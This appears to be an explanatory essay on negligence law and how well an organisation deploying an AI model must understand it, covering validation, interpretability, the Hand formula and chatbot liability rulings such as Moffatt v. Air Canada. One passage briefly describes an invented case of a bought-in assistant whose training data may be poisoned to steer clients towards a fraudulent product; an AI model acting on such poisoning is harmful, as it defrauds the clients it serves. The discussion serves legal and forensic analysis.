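# How well a deployer must understand its own AI model to claim due care

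## What it means to understand a model, and what due care is

An AI model is a computer program that turns data about a case into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules. Banks, hospitals and public bodies rely on such models for decisions about people. A person harmed by one of these decisions may ask a court to find that the organisation failed to take due care, meaning the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the circumstances. The answer depends partly on how well the organisation understood its model. Nobody, including the people who built it, can fully explain how a large modern model arrives at its outputs. Requiring complete understanding would therefore rule out most such models, but without some requirement to understand them, almost anything could be excused.

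Consider a lender that buys a credit model from a software company. The model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts, payment history and employment, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is too high. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own decisions or services, whether it built the model or bought it. The software company is the developer, the organisation that trained the model. Suppose the model overstates the risk of people who have recently changed jobs, and some of those the lender refuses lose a house purchase as a result. In court, they would argue that a careful lender would have found the fault before relying on the model, or noticed it soon after.

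A student loan lender has faced a version of this argument. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged in July 2025 that Earnest Operations had failed to take "reasonable measures" against unfair lending. The office alleged that the company had never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one group of applicants, whether or not the lender intended it. It also objected to an input that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, to training on arbitrary human decisions, and to inaccurate notices sent to refused applicants. None of these allegations depended on knowing what happened inside the model. The office brought them under consumer protection and fair lending law, not negligence, and they were never tried because the case settled.

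### Why a builder can know every number and not the reason

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and anyone with the code can find them. For example, a lending program might contain a line that refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income.

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no such line. It consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and an offset, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. To set the weights, the training program feeds the network records of past loans, compares each estimate with what the borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, and the result is a long list of weights. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding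 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, quotes a co-founder's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Even a tiny network can be hard to understand. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a network to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, using simulated patient records they had altered so that deaths among women farmers over 65 looked rarer than they were. The network's 209 weights and offsets would fit on a page, but no single one could hold the resulting error, because the error depends on sex, occupation and age together.

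They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to find the distorted group. When it could see the network's weights but could not run calculations, and was told to give its best estimate, it succeeded in two of three attempts. With a calculation tool it succeeded in all six attempts, including three in which it could see only the network's predictions, which suggests that being able to experiment mattered more than having the weights.

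General-purpose models have billions or trillions of such numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that this makes liability harder to assign. Some credit models are less opaque. A reader can follow a decision tree's branches from application to result, and *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, classes such models as inherently interpretable. A lender often has some choice about how opaque a model to buy.

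### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding a model" can mean several things, and an argument about due care quickly becomes confused if the two sides mean different ones. The four meanings used here are working distinctions, not legal ones.

*Measured performance* is knowledge of how often the model is right, and for whom. If the lender's model gave a thousand borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default, the lender would check whether about fifty of them defaulted, and whether the rate was similar among those who had recently changed jobs. Bank supervisors call this comparison of outputs with later events "outcomes analysis". It requires records and time, but no knowledge of how the model works internally. In lending, theTheoretical comparison is incomplete because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

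A model's good results last only as long as the conditions that produced them, so a deployer also needs to know the model's *known limits of use*, the circumstances in which it should not rely on the model or should do so only with extra checks. For the lender, these might include applicants with no credit history or a sudden rise in interest rates. Upstart, an American lending platform, met such a limit in 2025. The D&O Diary reported in *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) that the company blamed a disappointing third quarter on its Model 22, which had "overreacted" to signals about the wider economy and cut approvals. The company acknowledged that it had also deliberately made the model more conservative about credit, so only part of the damage was unexpected.

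A refused applicant wants *reasons for a single output*, in this case the refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" to mean the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a person. Where the model is opaque, the reasons usually come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate technique produces after the output. One common technique, SHAP, divides a score among the inputs, attributing part of it to income, for example, and part to payment history. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to the application and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, the lender refused an applicant earning £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000.

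Such accounts can be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list known failings, including explanations that do not match what the model did, explanations that change drastically after a small change in the input, and the lack of any agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. A plausible reason on a refusal letter is therefore weak evidence that the lender understands its model.

*Internal mechanism* is knowledge of what each part of the network does in the calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean the extent to which a person can understand these inner workings, and the word also names the research that tries to increase that understanding. For the lending model, an engineer would have to find the nodes that respond to a recent change of job, show how they feed into the score, and show that disabling them changes decisions as predicted. OpenAI's researchers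 did something close to this with a small language model that they had trained with most of its weights forced to zero. They isolated the few connections the model uses to decide whether to close a piece of text in computer code with a single or a double quotation mark. Those connections still did the job after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at it when they deleted only those connections. Large parts of models trained this way remain unexplained, and how far such tools help with bigger models still has to be tested.

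Official documents differ in how they use "explainability" and "interpretability". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses them almost the other way round, with explainability for how a system reached a decision and interpretability for why, and for what the decision means to its user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn against treating explainability as a yes-or-no property. A supervisor may conclude only that a model is explainable to a certain extent, and how much is enough depends on the context and on who is asking.

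A firm can understand its model's internal mechanism and still lack some of the other three kinds of understanding. The software company's engineers might be able to trace exactly how the network handles missed payments without ever having tried it on self-employed applicants. They would understand part of the mechanism but not know an important limit on the model's use. Liu and Yang saw a related failure when GPT-6 Astra had to describe larger networks without a calculation tool. It worked out correctly how the prediction responded to small changes around one typical patient, then extended that pattern to everyone and reported effects that did not exist. In the same study, the opposite happened when the model located the distorted group exactly from predictions alone. The networks were small and had simple planted faults, and a well-designed script without AI did about as well as the weaker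 language models in the test. The results still show that one kind of understanding cannot replace another, so a lender accused of failing to test its model could not answer the charge with a diagram of the network.

### Negligence, and the place of breach in it

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In the United States it is mostly state law, and details vary, but a claimant generally has to prove four things, which the legal scholar Bryan Choi sets out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024).

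- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Courts now read this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of the care it owed.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it.
- Damage: the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises.

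A negligence claim against the lender would run into trouble on the last of these, because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, and a refused loan usually causes no other kind. A minority of courts allow recovery where they can limit the class of claimants. The lender could also contest causation by arguing that no sensible amount of testing would have exposed the fault. But the question of what a careful deployer should have known is the same when a hospital's model injures a patient, and regulators put much the same question to lenders under other laws, as the Earnest allegations show. That question is part of breach, which is the subject from here on.

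The standard is objective, meaning that a court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, whatever the defendant knew. Choi, who writes mainly about the people who build models, infers from this that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Following industry practice is not a complete defence either, since a whole industry may be careless. But Choi does not expect a reasonable modeller to adopt cutting-edge research before it is established in practice. Choi also argues that users of pretrained systems can be negligent if they use them carelessly.

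For the lender, this sets rough lower and upper limits on what due care requires. Comparing predictions with repayments is a long-established technique, and a lender that never did it would struggle to claim it had been careful. Reverse-engineering the network is still largely research, and a court would be unlikely to fault a lender merely for not attempting it. In the hard cases between these limits, judges weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it might have prevented, a familiar approach in American negligence law. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the established customs of the profession, because opinion about good practice is still so divided. That standard would favor a defendant who followed a respectable minority method.

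Strict product liability is a separate route, in which the claimant must prove that a product was defective but need not prove that anyone was careless. Claimants usually sue those who make and sell the product. Choi observes that American courts have reintroduced so much reasonableness into strict liability that it now differs less from negligence than its name suggests.

### What a deployer is in a position to learn

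A court deciding what the lender should have known must also consider what it could have found out, which depends on how the lender got its model. Auditors sort access into levels. Black-box methods study a model only through its inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change its internal numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and adds an intermediate "grey-box" level for a firm that has the records of a system's use but not the model's internals.

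A lender that trained its own model can examine all of this. The training data may be the most valuable part. If the model learned from years of arbitrary decisions by loan officers, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest's models, the lender can see that in the data before running any tests.

A lender is in a less comfortable position if it downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own machines. It can keep one version unchanged, put a disputed application through it again, inspect the internal numbers and train the model further. But it usually lacks the history of how the model was made. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which makes the case for fully open models, points out that an organisation can't rebuild a model on a different mix of data from the weights alone, because the developer may never have released the data or the recipe. *The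 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of the companies that build large general-purpose models, put average transparency at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Developers of open models scored above the average.

The third lender can only send applications through a vendor's interface and receive scores. It cannot inspect the model's weights, and the vendor may replace the model without notice, so a test run in March may describe a model that is no longer in use in June. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented financial advice firm that buys in an AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can use its own logs and its instructions to the assistant to check whether someone tampered with the documents the assistant consults, but only the vendor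 can check whether someone poisoned the model's training data. A regulator who investigates later without the logs or weights has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence.

Many financial firms are in a similar position. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Regulators cannot always make up for this lack of understanding. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the federal supervisor of credit unions had no authority to examine the technology companies that credit unions increasingly depend on.

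Even so, a vendor's secrecy is not a general excuse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, acknowledges that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or method, but still treats understanding the model's design, development data and performance as sound practice. A lender can obtain some of this information only by asking for it before signing the contract. It can measure performance itself, and find many of the limits of use, by sending the model test applications and tracking what borrowers do. It may even be better placed than the developer to do so, since *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people outside a company often observe behaviour that its controlled tests do not bring out. Liu and Yang draw a similar lesson from their small networks, where an audit that needed no disclosure of the weights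 was as good as any they ran. *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, predicts that black-box study will reach its limits with the most capable models and that deeper access will matter more.

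## Two tugboat cases: how courts weigh the cost of a precaution

The best-known way American courts weigh the cost of a precaution comes from two cases about barge accidents. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, wrote both opinions. In each case, the missing precaution was a way to get information. In one, a radio would have brought a weather forecast, and in the other, a man on board would have noticed a leak. A deployer deciding how thoroughly to investigate its model faces the same kind of choice.

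### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. According to Hand's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on 8 March. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge behind each tug leaked and sank.

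A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts at ten every morning and evening. Four other tows had put into the Breakwater after the morning forecast, some of them partly because they saw others do it. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong", but neither tug received it. The only radios on board were broken sets that belonged to the masters, who kept them partly as toys. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like that one.

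The owner could point out that the industry had not generally adopted radios and that only one line supplied them to its tugs. Hand answered that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned crews of dangers they could not otherwise learn of. The court held the tugs liable jointly with the barges, whose pumps had failed. Strictly, it found the tugs unseaworthy, or unfit for their voyage, but lawyers now read the passage on custom as a general statement about negligence.

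The same rule appears in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often adopt. Under section 295A of the second edition, custom is a factor to consider, but it does not control where a reasonable person would not follow it (reproduced in Steenson and Wahlund, 2011, *Minnesota Negligence Law*). Custom still counts for a good deal. Hand conceded that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, and he had no settled practice to overrule, since some tugs carried radios and others did not.

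The fact that few organisations look inside their models is therefore evidence that a careful deployer need not do so. That evidence weakens as tools for doing this become cheaper and more reliable, and as some competitors start using them. Compliance with published standards can also help show care, and Choi expects it to be persuasive evidence but not automatic proof.

### The barge with nobody aboard

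Hand expressed this weighing as a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). On 4 January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour, with five other barges moored outside her. The tug Carroll came to move a barge from the next pier. A deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the Anna C's lines, but not well enough, and all six barges drifted away. The Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she soon sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and later made up a story to explain his absence.

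The tug's side was to blame for the drifting. That left the question of whether the barge's owner, the Conners company, had also been careless, which would reduce what it could recover for the sinking. Earlier decisions about absent bargees pointed both ways. Hand concluded that no general rule could settle such cases, because the danger varied with the place and time. The owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

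B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but also that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. Because tugs were constantly moving barges in and out of the busy wartime harbour, he thought it fair to require someone aboard during working hours unless there was an excuse for absence. The Conners company therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether it also needed someone aboard at night, and thought custom might properly decide the question. The Restatement's third edition, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, keeps the three variables but presents them as "primary factors" in judging reasonable care, without the algebra.

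### What an investigation is worth

Inspecting a model does not prevent harm by itself. It helps only if it finds a flaw in time for the deployer to do something about it. Let d be the extra chance that an inspection will find a flaw that exists. The inspection is due, meaning that a careful deployer would carry it out, if

B < d × P × L.

Here P is the chance that the model has such a flaw, and L is the harm the flaw would do if nobody found it.

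In an invented example, an organisation uses a model for 200,000 decisions a year. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which would spoil 1 per cent of the decisions, costing the people affected $5,000 per decision. The flaw would spoil 2,000 decisions and do $10 million of harm a year. Multiplying that harm by the 5 per cent chance that the flaw exists gives an expected loss of $500,000 a year.

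A validation, which checks whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie, would cost $100,000 and catch 60 per cent of such flaws. It would save $300,000 on average, so due care requires it. The organisation could then pay engineers another $400,000 to inspect the model's internal mechanism, which would raise the share caught to 70 per cent. This would save only $50,000 more on average, so due care does not require it. But if each error cost $100,000, as a medical error might, the expected loss would be $10 million and the inspection would save $1 million. Due care would then require the inspection too.

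| Step | Cost | Flaws caught | Saving at $5,000 per error | Saving at $100,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | $100,000 | 60% | $300,000: due | $6 million: due |
| Internal inspection after validation | $400,000 | a further 10 points | $50,000: not due | $1 million: due |

The required depth of understanding therefore rises with the stakes and with how much an inspection reveals. At $5,000 per error, validation leaves an expected loss of $200,000, so the $400,000 inspection would not be due even if it found every remaining flaw. At $100,000 per error, it would be due if it found more than a further 4 points. The 10-point figure is made up, but researchers have begun to measure the real one by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

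How long the model is used also matters. If the organisation kept it for ten years, and the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden throughout, the inspection would save $500,000 even at the lower stakes, so due care would require it.

L includes harm to other people. An organisation that counted only its own losses would investigate too little, because most of the harm from a wrongful refusal or a missed diagnosis falls on someone else. Each step also has to justify its own cost. Treated as a single $500,000 package, the two inspections would save $350,000 at the lower stakes and look like a waste of money, yet leaving out the validation would still be careless. Judging each step separately fits how lawyers argue breach. CALI's *Negligence*, an online casebook, advises readers to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not.

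### When ignorance is a fault

An organisation that skipped the validation might truthfully say that it knew of no flaw, but courts have long treated that as a weak defence. In Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case of 1837 included in Open Casebook's *Negligence*, a man stacked hay near a neighbour's property. When the neighbour warned him that it might catch fire, he said "he would chance it", and the hay caught fire. He insisted that the stack had posed no risk, but the court judged him by what a prudent person would have recognised. Unusual expertise can raise the standard. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the Restatement's third edition takes account of skills or knowledge beyond those of most people. A bank with its own machine-learning specialists may therefore have to notice problems that a small lender would miss.

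Menlove had been warned, but later courts found fault even without a warning. In the Pennsylvania case *Delair v. McAdoo* (1936), a driver's tyre burst as he was overtaking, and his car swerved into another. Witnesses said the tyre had worn through to the fabric. Chief Justice Kephart wrote that an owner who says he does not know about such a defect "must know". The law treats drivers as if they knew whatever a reasonable inspection would have shown them. An owner who makes such an inspection and finds nothing is not responsible for the defect.

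The Supreme Court of Rhode Island applied similar reasoning to a less visible fault in *Harvey v. Corr* (1960). The steering of a 13-year-old Chevrolet failed because a spring had broken. The driver had greased and oiled the car periodically and had noticed nothing wrong, but there was no evidence that anyone had inspected it. The court, in an opinion by Justice Frost, thought that ordinary prudence required inspecting a car of that age at reasonable intervals. A deployer that keeps its model running but never checks whether it still works is in much the same position as the driver. Frost did not discuss whether an inspection would have revealed the weak spring, although the value of inspecting depends on that under Hand's formula.

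The comparison with cars has limits. Kephart thought any ordinary person knows the danger of a tyre worn to the fabric, so the jury needed no expert. Few jurors know how a credit model fails, so a claimant would probably need an expert to explain what reasonable validation involves and show that it would have found the flaw.

Lack of competence can also be a fault. Steenson and Wahlund reproduce two more sections of the Restatement on this point. Section 300 requires the preparation that a reasonable person would recognise as necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk. Section 299A requires anyone practising a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, unless that person claims to have more or less. In *Eveleth v. Ruble* (1974), the Minnesota Supreme Court also considered the kind of problem that a service supplier had claimed it could solve.

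By the same reasoning, a hospital may be careless in relying on a model if nobody there can understand the model's validation report. It could hire someone who can, or choose a simpler model.

Deployers also need to know something about the people who use their models. A comment reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) requires an actor to know the "habits and propensities of human beings". One such habit is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. A deployer that relies on its staff to catch the model's errors should expect the staff to miss some.

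### Flaws that no inspection would find

If no inspection could reveal a flaw, d is zero and no inspection is due, whatever the stakes. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a hospital model that finds tumours from image patterns no clinician can see. The burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity", and Htin notes that some would conclude the hospital is not negligent, but that would follow only if checking were the only precaution available.

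Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that the strain of a gale will often expose weak spots in a hull "which no diligence can discover", so a leak does not by itself make a barge unfit. He added that this is why a barge needs pumps. The barge owners lost partly because they had examined the pumps only perfunctorily. For a deployer, the equivalent of a pump is anything that limits the damage from an error the deployer cannot predict, such as a cap on the size of an automatic decision or a quick way to reverse one. If no such safeguard would work, the remaining precaution is to use the model for less, or not at all.

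The burden of narrower use is mainly the benefit the deployer gives up. Suppose that an error would cost $100,000 on 50,000 of the 200,000 decisions in the invented example and $5,000 on the rest, and that no inspection could find the flaw. The expected loss on the 50,000 decisions is $2.5 million a year. If handing them back to staff costs an extra $1 million, the organisation should do it, unless the staff would make additional mistakes costing more than $1.5 million. The expected loss on the other 150,000 decisions is only $375,000, so keeping the model for them is reasonable if its advantage over the best alternative is worth more than that.

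This changes what a deployer can argue about causation. If a claimant says the deployer should have inspected the model, the deployer can reply that an inspection would have found nothing. That reply does not answer a claim that it should not have used the model for large decisions at all. Choi similarly argues that a developer probably remains responsible for releasing something volatile without proper controls, even if the system's behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the specific harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to a deployer that knew how little anyone could find out about its model.

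### Objections to the formula

Htin points out that nobody has good figures for P, partly because AI failures can stay hidden in internal logs and confidential agreements. A court may then infer carelessness from the accident itself. Often, though, a rough range is enough. At $5,000 per error, due care requires the validation in the example if the chance of a hidden flaw is above about 1.7 per cent, but requires the internal inspection only if that chance is above 40 per cent. A judge who knew only that the chance was between 3 and 10 per cent could still decide that the validation was required and the inspection was not.

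*The T.J. Hooper* also suggests a safeguard against hindsight. Hand gave weight to the masters who had taken shelter before anyone knew how bad the storm would be, and courts could similarly consider what other deployers were checking at the time. Htin hopes that compulsory incident reports and insurers' records will produce better estimates, but with a new kind of model, the range of estimates may still be too wide to settle anything.

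Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is even harder to defend when the loss would be catastrophic. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $100,000, so the formula alone justifies spending no more to prevent it than to prevent a certain loss of $100,000. Many people would want a wider margin of safety. Hand allowed for one when he wrote of a "coefficient of prudence" and said that a master should not put his tow to every test it might survive.

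A court can count the full $10 billion when deciding what care required, but collecting that much in damages is harder. In both cases the tug owners sought to limit their liability, as maritime law allowed. A firm's liability is also limited in practice by what it can pay, and the threat of damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to take care. For harms on that scale, negligence law needs support from safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

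Multiplying P by L is open to a moral objection when the harm is bodily, because it seems to put a price on someone's life. The objection reflects an old disagreement about whether tort law exists to minimise the cost of accidents or to do justice between the injurer and the victim. *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022), an essay by drafters of the Restatement, says that such theories play virtually no role in their work. Courts already put sums on injuries when they award damages, and a hospital that refused to compare costs would still have to divide a limited safety budget. Skipping a cheap validation is careless on either view of tort law. The disagreement matters more when a hospital skips an expensive inspection because its cost slightly exceeds P times L, and a jury might well find that excuse unpersuasive.

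An argument that a deployer should have used its model more narrowly, or not at all, meets a different kind of resistance, because courts are reluctant to say that an activity should not have taken place. In an 1881 passage included in Open Casebook, Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the public generally benefits from people's activity, so the law should not make them pay for harm merely because they acted. Usually a court can decide a smaller question. Kephart had to decide only whether a car with that tyre should have been on the road, not whether people should drive. A court could likewise find a lender careless for using an untested model on large mortgages without ruling on automated lending in general.

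That answer fails when a service could not exist without the model, because rejecting the tool would then mean rejecting the activity. Strict liability would avoid the question by making the firm pay for the harm whether or not it should have offered the service. But Choi argues that strict liability is meant to make firms use their superior knowledge of how to reduce harm, and that it merely penalises firms that do not know how to do so at a reasonable cost.

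## Air Canada's chatbot: negligence when a tool is opaque

A court can decide whether a deployer took reasonable care without learning how its model works. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, did so in February 2024 in a dispute over an airline fare.

### What the tribunal decided

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the part of the reply reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price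 tickets both ways and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. Courts allow this kind of claim for purely financial loss, so Moffatt did not face the obstacle that would probably defeat a refused borrower's claim.

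Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but it did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because the airline never produced them.

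Rivers found in a single sentence that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it could have been a language model or a set of scripted replies, but this made no difference to the result. Air Canada could have found the contradiction through a simple test of measured performance, by asking the chatbot common questions about fares and comparing the replies with its written policy. But Rivers did not identify this or any other precaution, or weigh its burden against the risk as the Hand formula would require. Rivers went directly from the error to a finding of fault. An airline whose thoroughly tested chatbot gave one wrong answer in 100,000 might deserve a different result, but the ruling's reasoning does not distinguish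 that case from Air Canada's.

Other courts do not have to follow the decision. Rivers decided it on written submissions, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message to a law discussion list, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court. The ruling is persuasive on the point that a business is responsible for the information its website gives customers, but it is a much weaker guide to how much testing is enough.

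### Later rulings

German courts have since gone further on responsibility. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery business whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that neither held that title, and that the company was liable even if the chatbot had learned from accurate data. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, records that the website advertised the specialist titles of some employed doctors but never attributed one to the directors. The chatbot may have confused the directors with those employees. If so, checking the training data alone would not have revealed the error, but asking the chatbot a few questions about each doctor probably would have.

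The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this as consistent with the Canadian decision. As of June 2026, the ruling was not final and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Later the same month, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing false claims about a publishing house. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had described the publisher as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court treated the summary as Google's own content because it made claims found in none of the pages it cited. Google also could not rely on users to check the summary, because it read as a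 complete answer and carried no visible warning. Security Management reported that Google would appeal.

Neither German case was about negligence. Once each court had decided that the false statement was the company's own, it could order the company to stop making it, however careful the company had been. Vetrugno concludes that a board can be accountable for an AI system's output without understanding every output, provided it has the means to control the system. That is a fair reading of rulings about who must stop a false statement, but a claim for damages for negligence also depends on what the company knew and did.

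It mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, where OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued for defamation. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that knowing a model can make mistakes is not negligence in itself, because otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took.

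Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, that the company's efforts to reduce such errors led the industry. The claim would have failed anyway, since the journalist did not believe the summary and Walters conceded that it had caused no actual damage. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that the court then applies to it, which weakens the reasoning on care. Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to demand more than an industry's usual practice, but a claimant still has to show what more was possible.

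OpenAI won on the question of care with evidence of what it had done, while Air Canada offered no such evidence and lost. The lack of evidence counted against the claimant in the Georgia case and against the company in the British Columbia case.

### Errors that the user cannot catch

Claimants may often lack such evidence when a model is opaque. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that, more fundamentally, the person using the model may have had no way to be careful.

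Selbst distinguishes AI that copies a human ability from AI that goes beyond one. When a self-driving car hits something, anyone watching can see the mistake. A medical model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors cannot see, so when it recommends an unexpected treatment, the doctor cannot tell whether it has found something new or made an error. Negligence law asks whether more care would have prevented the harm, but no amount of care in reading the model's recommendations would let the doctor tell the good ones from the bad. A court could hold the doctor liable for every error or for none, and Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose liability for every error. If doctors are not liable, injured patients would regularly go without compensation, even if the model reduced total injuries.

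Everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong, and a misdiagnosed patient is an obvious victim. But the doctor cannot foresee which recommendation will be wrong, so this is not quite the usual legal problem of foreseeability. Making the model interpretable helps only when its reasoning conflicts with something the doctor knows. Selbst suggests that if doctors saw that the model linked skin cancer to pneumonia, they would have no idea whether the link was real.

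Courts have long dealt with things nobody fully understood. Selbst concedes in a footnote that makers do not completely understand how some drugs work, and that product liability law has handled such products before. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that courts judge human error without fully understanding how the brain works. In cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the car's overall fatality rate. In cases about whether an employer hired or supervised staff carelessly, they look at accident rates and training. The same kinds of evidence would be available about a hospital's model.

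This reply is stronger against the hospital than against the doctor. The doctor judges one recommendation for one patient, but the hospital decided whether to buy the model, whether to test it on local patients, which cases to exclude and whether to keep tracking its errors. Selbst's argument assumes that using the model was reasonable, and a court can test that assumption by examining how carefully the hospital made those decisions.

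Selbst expects that people may learn which cases a model gets wrong, which would let negligence law work normally again. This might not happen, because developers keep their error records secret, models behave differently once they have adapted to local data, and the technology may change before the law catches up. A hospital can overcome much of the first two problems for its own model by measuring its own results.

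Patients harmed by a well-tested model that the hospital used within its known limits would still go uncompensated. Selbst accepts that negligence law already leaves some accidents without a remedy, and thinks the law fails only if such cases become too common. Whether they will depends on error rates, which nobody can determine by legal argument.

### Inferring fault from a malfunction

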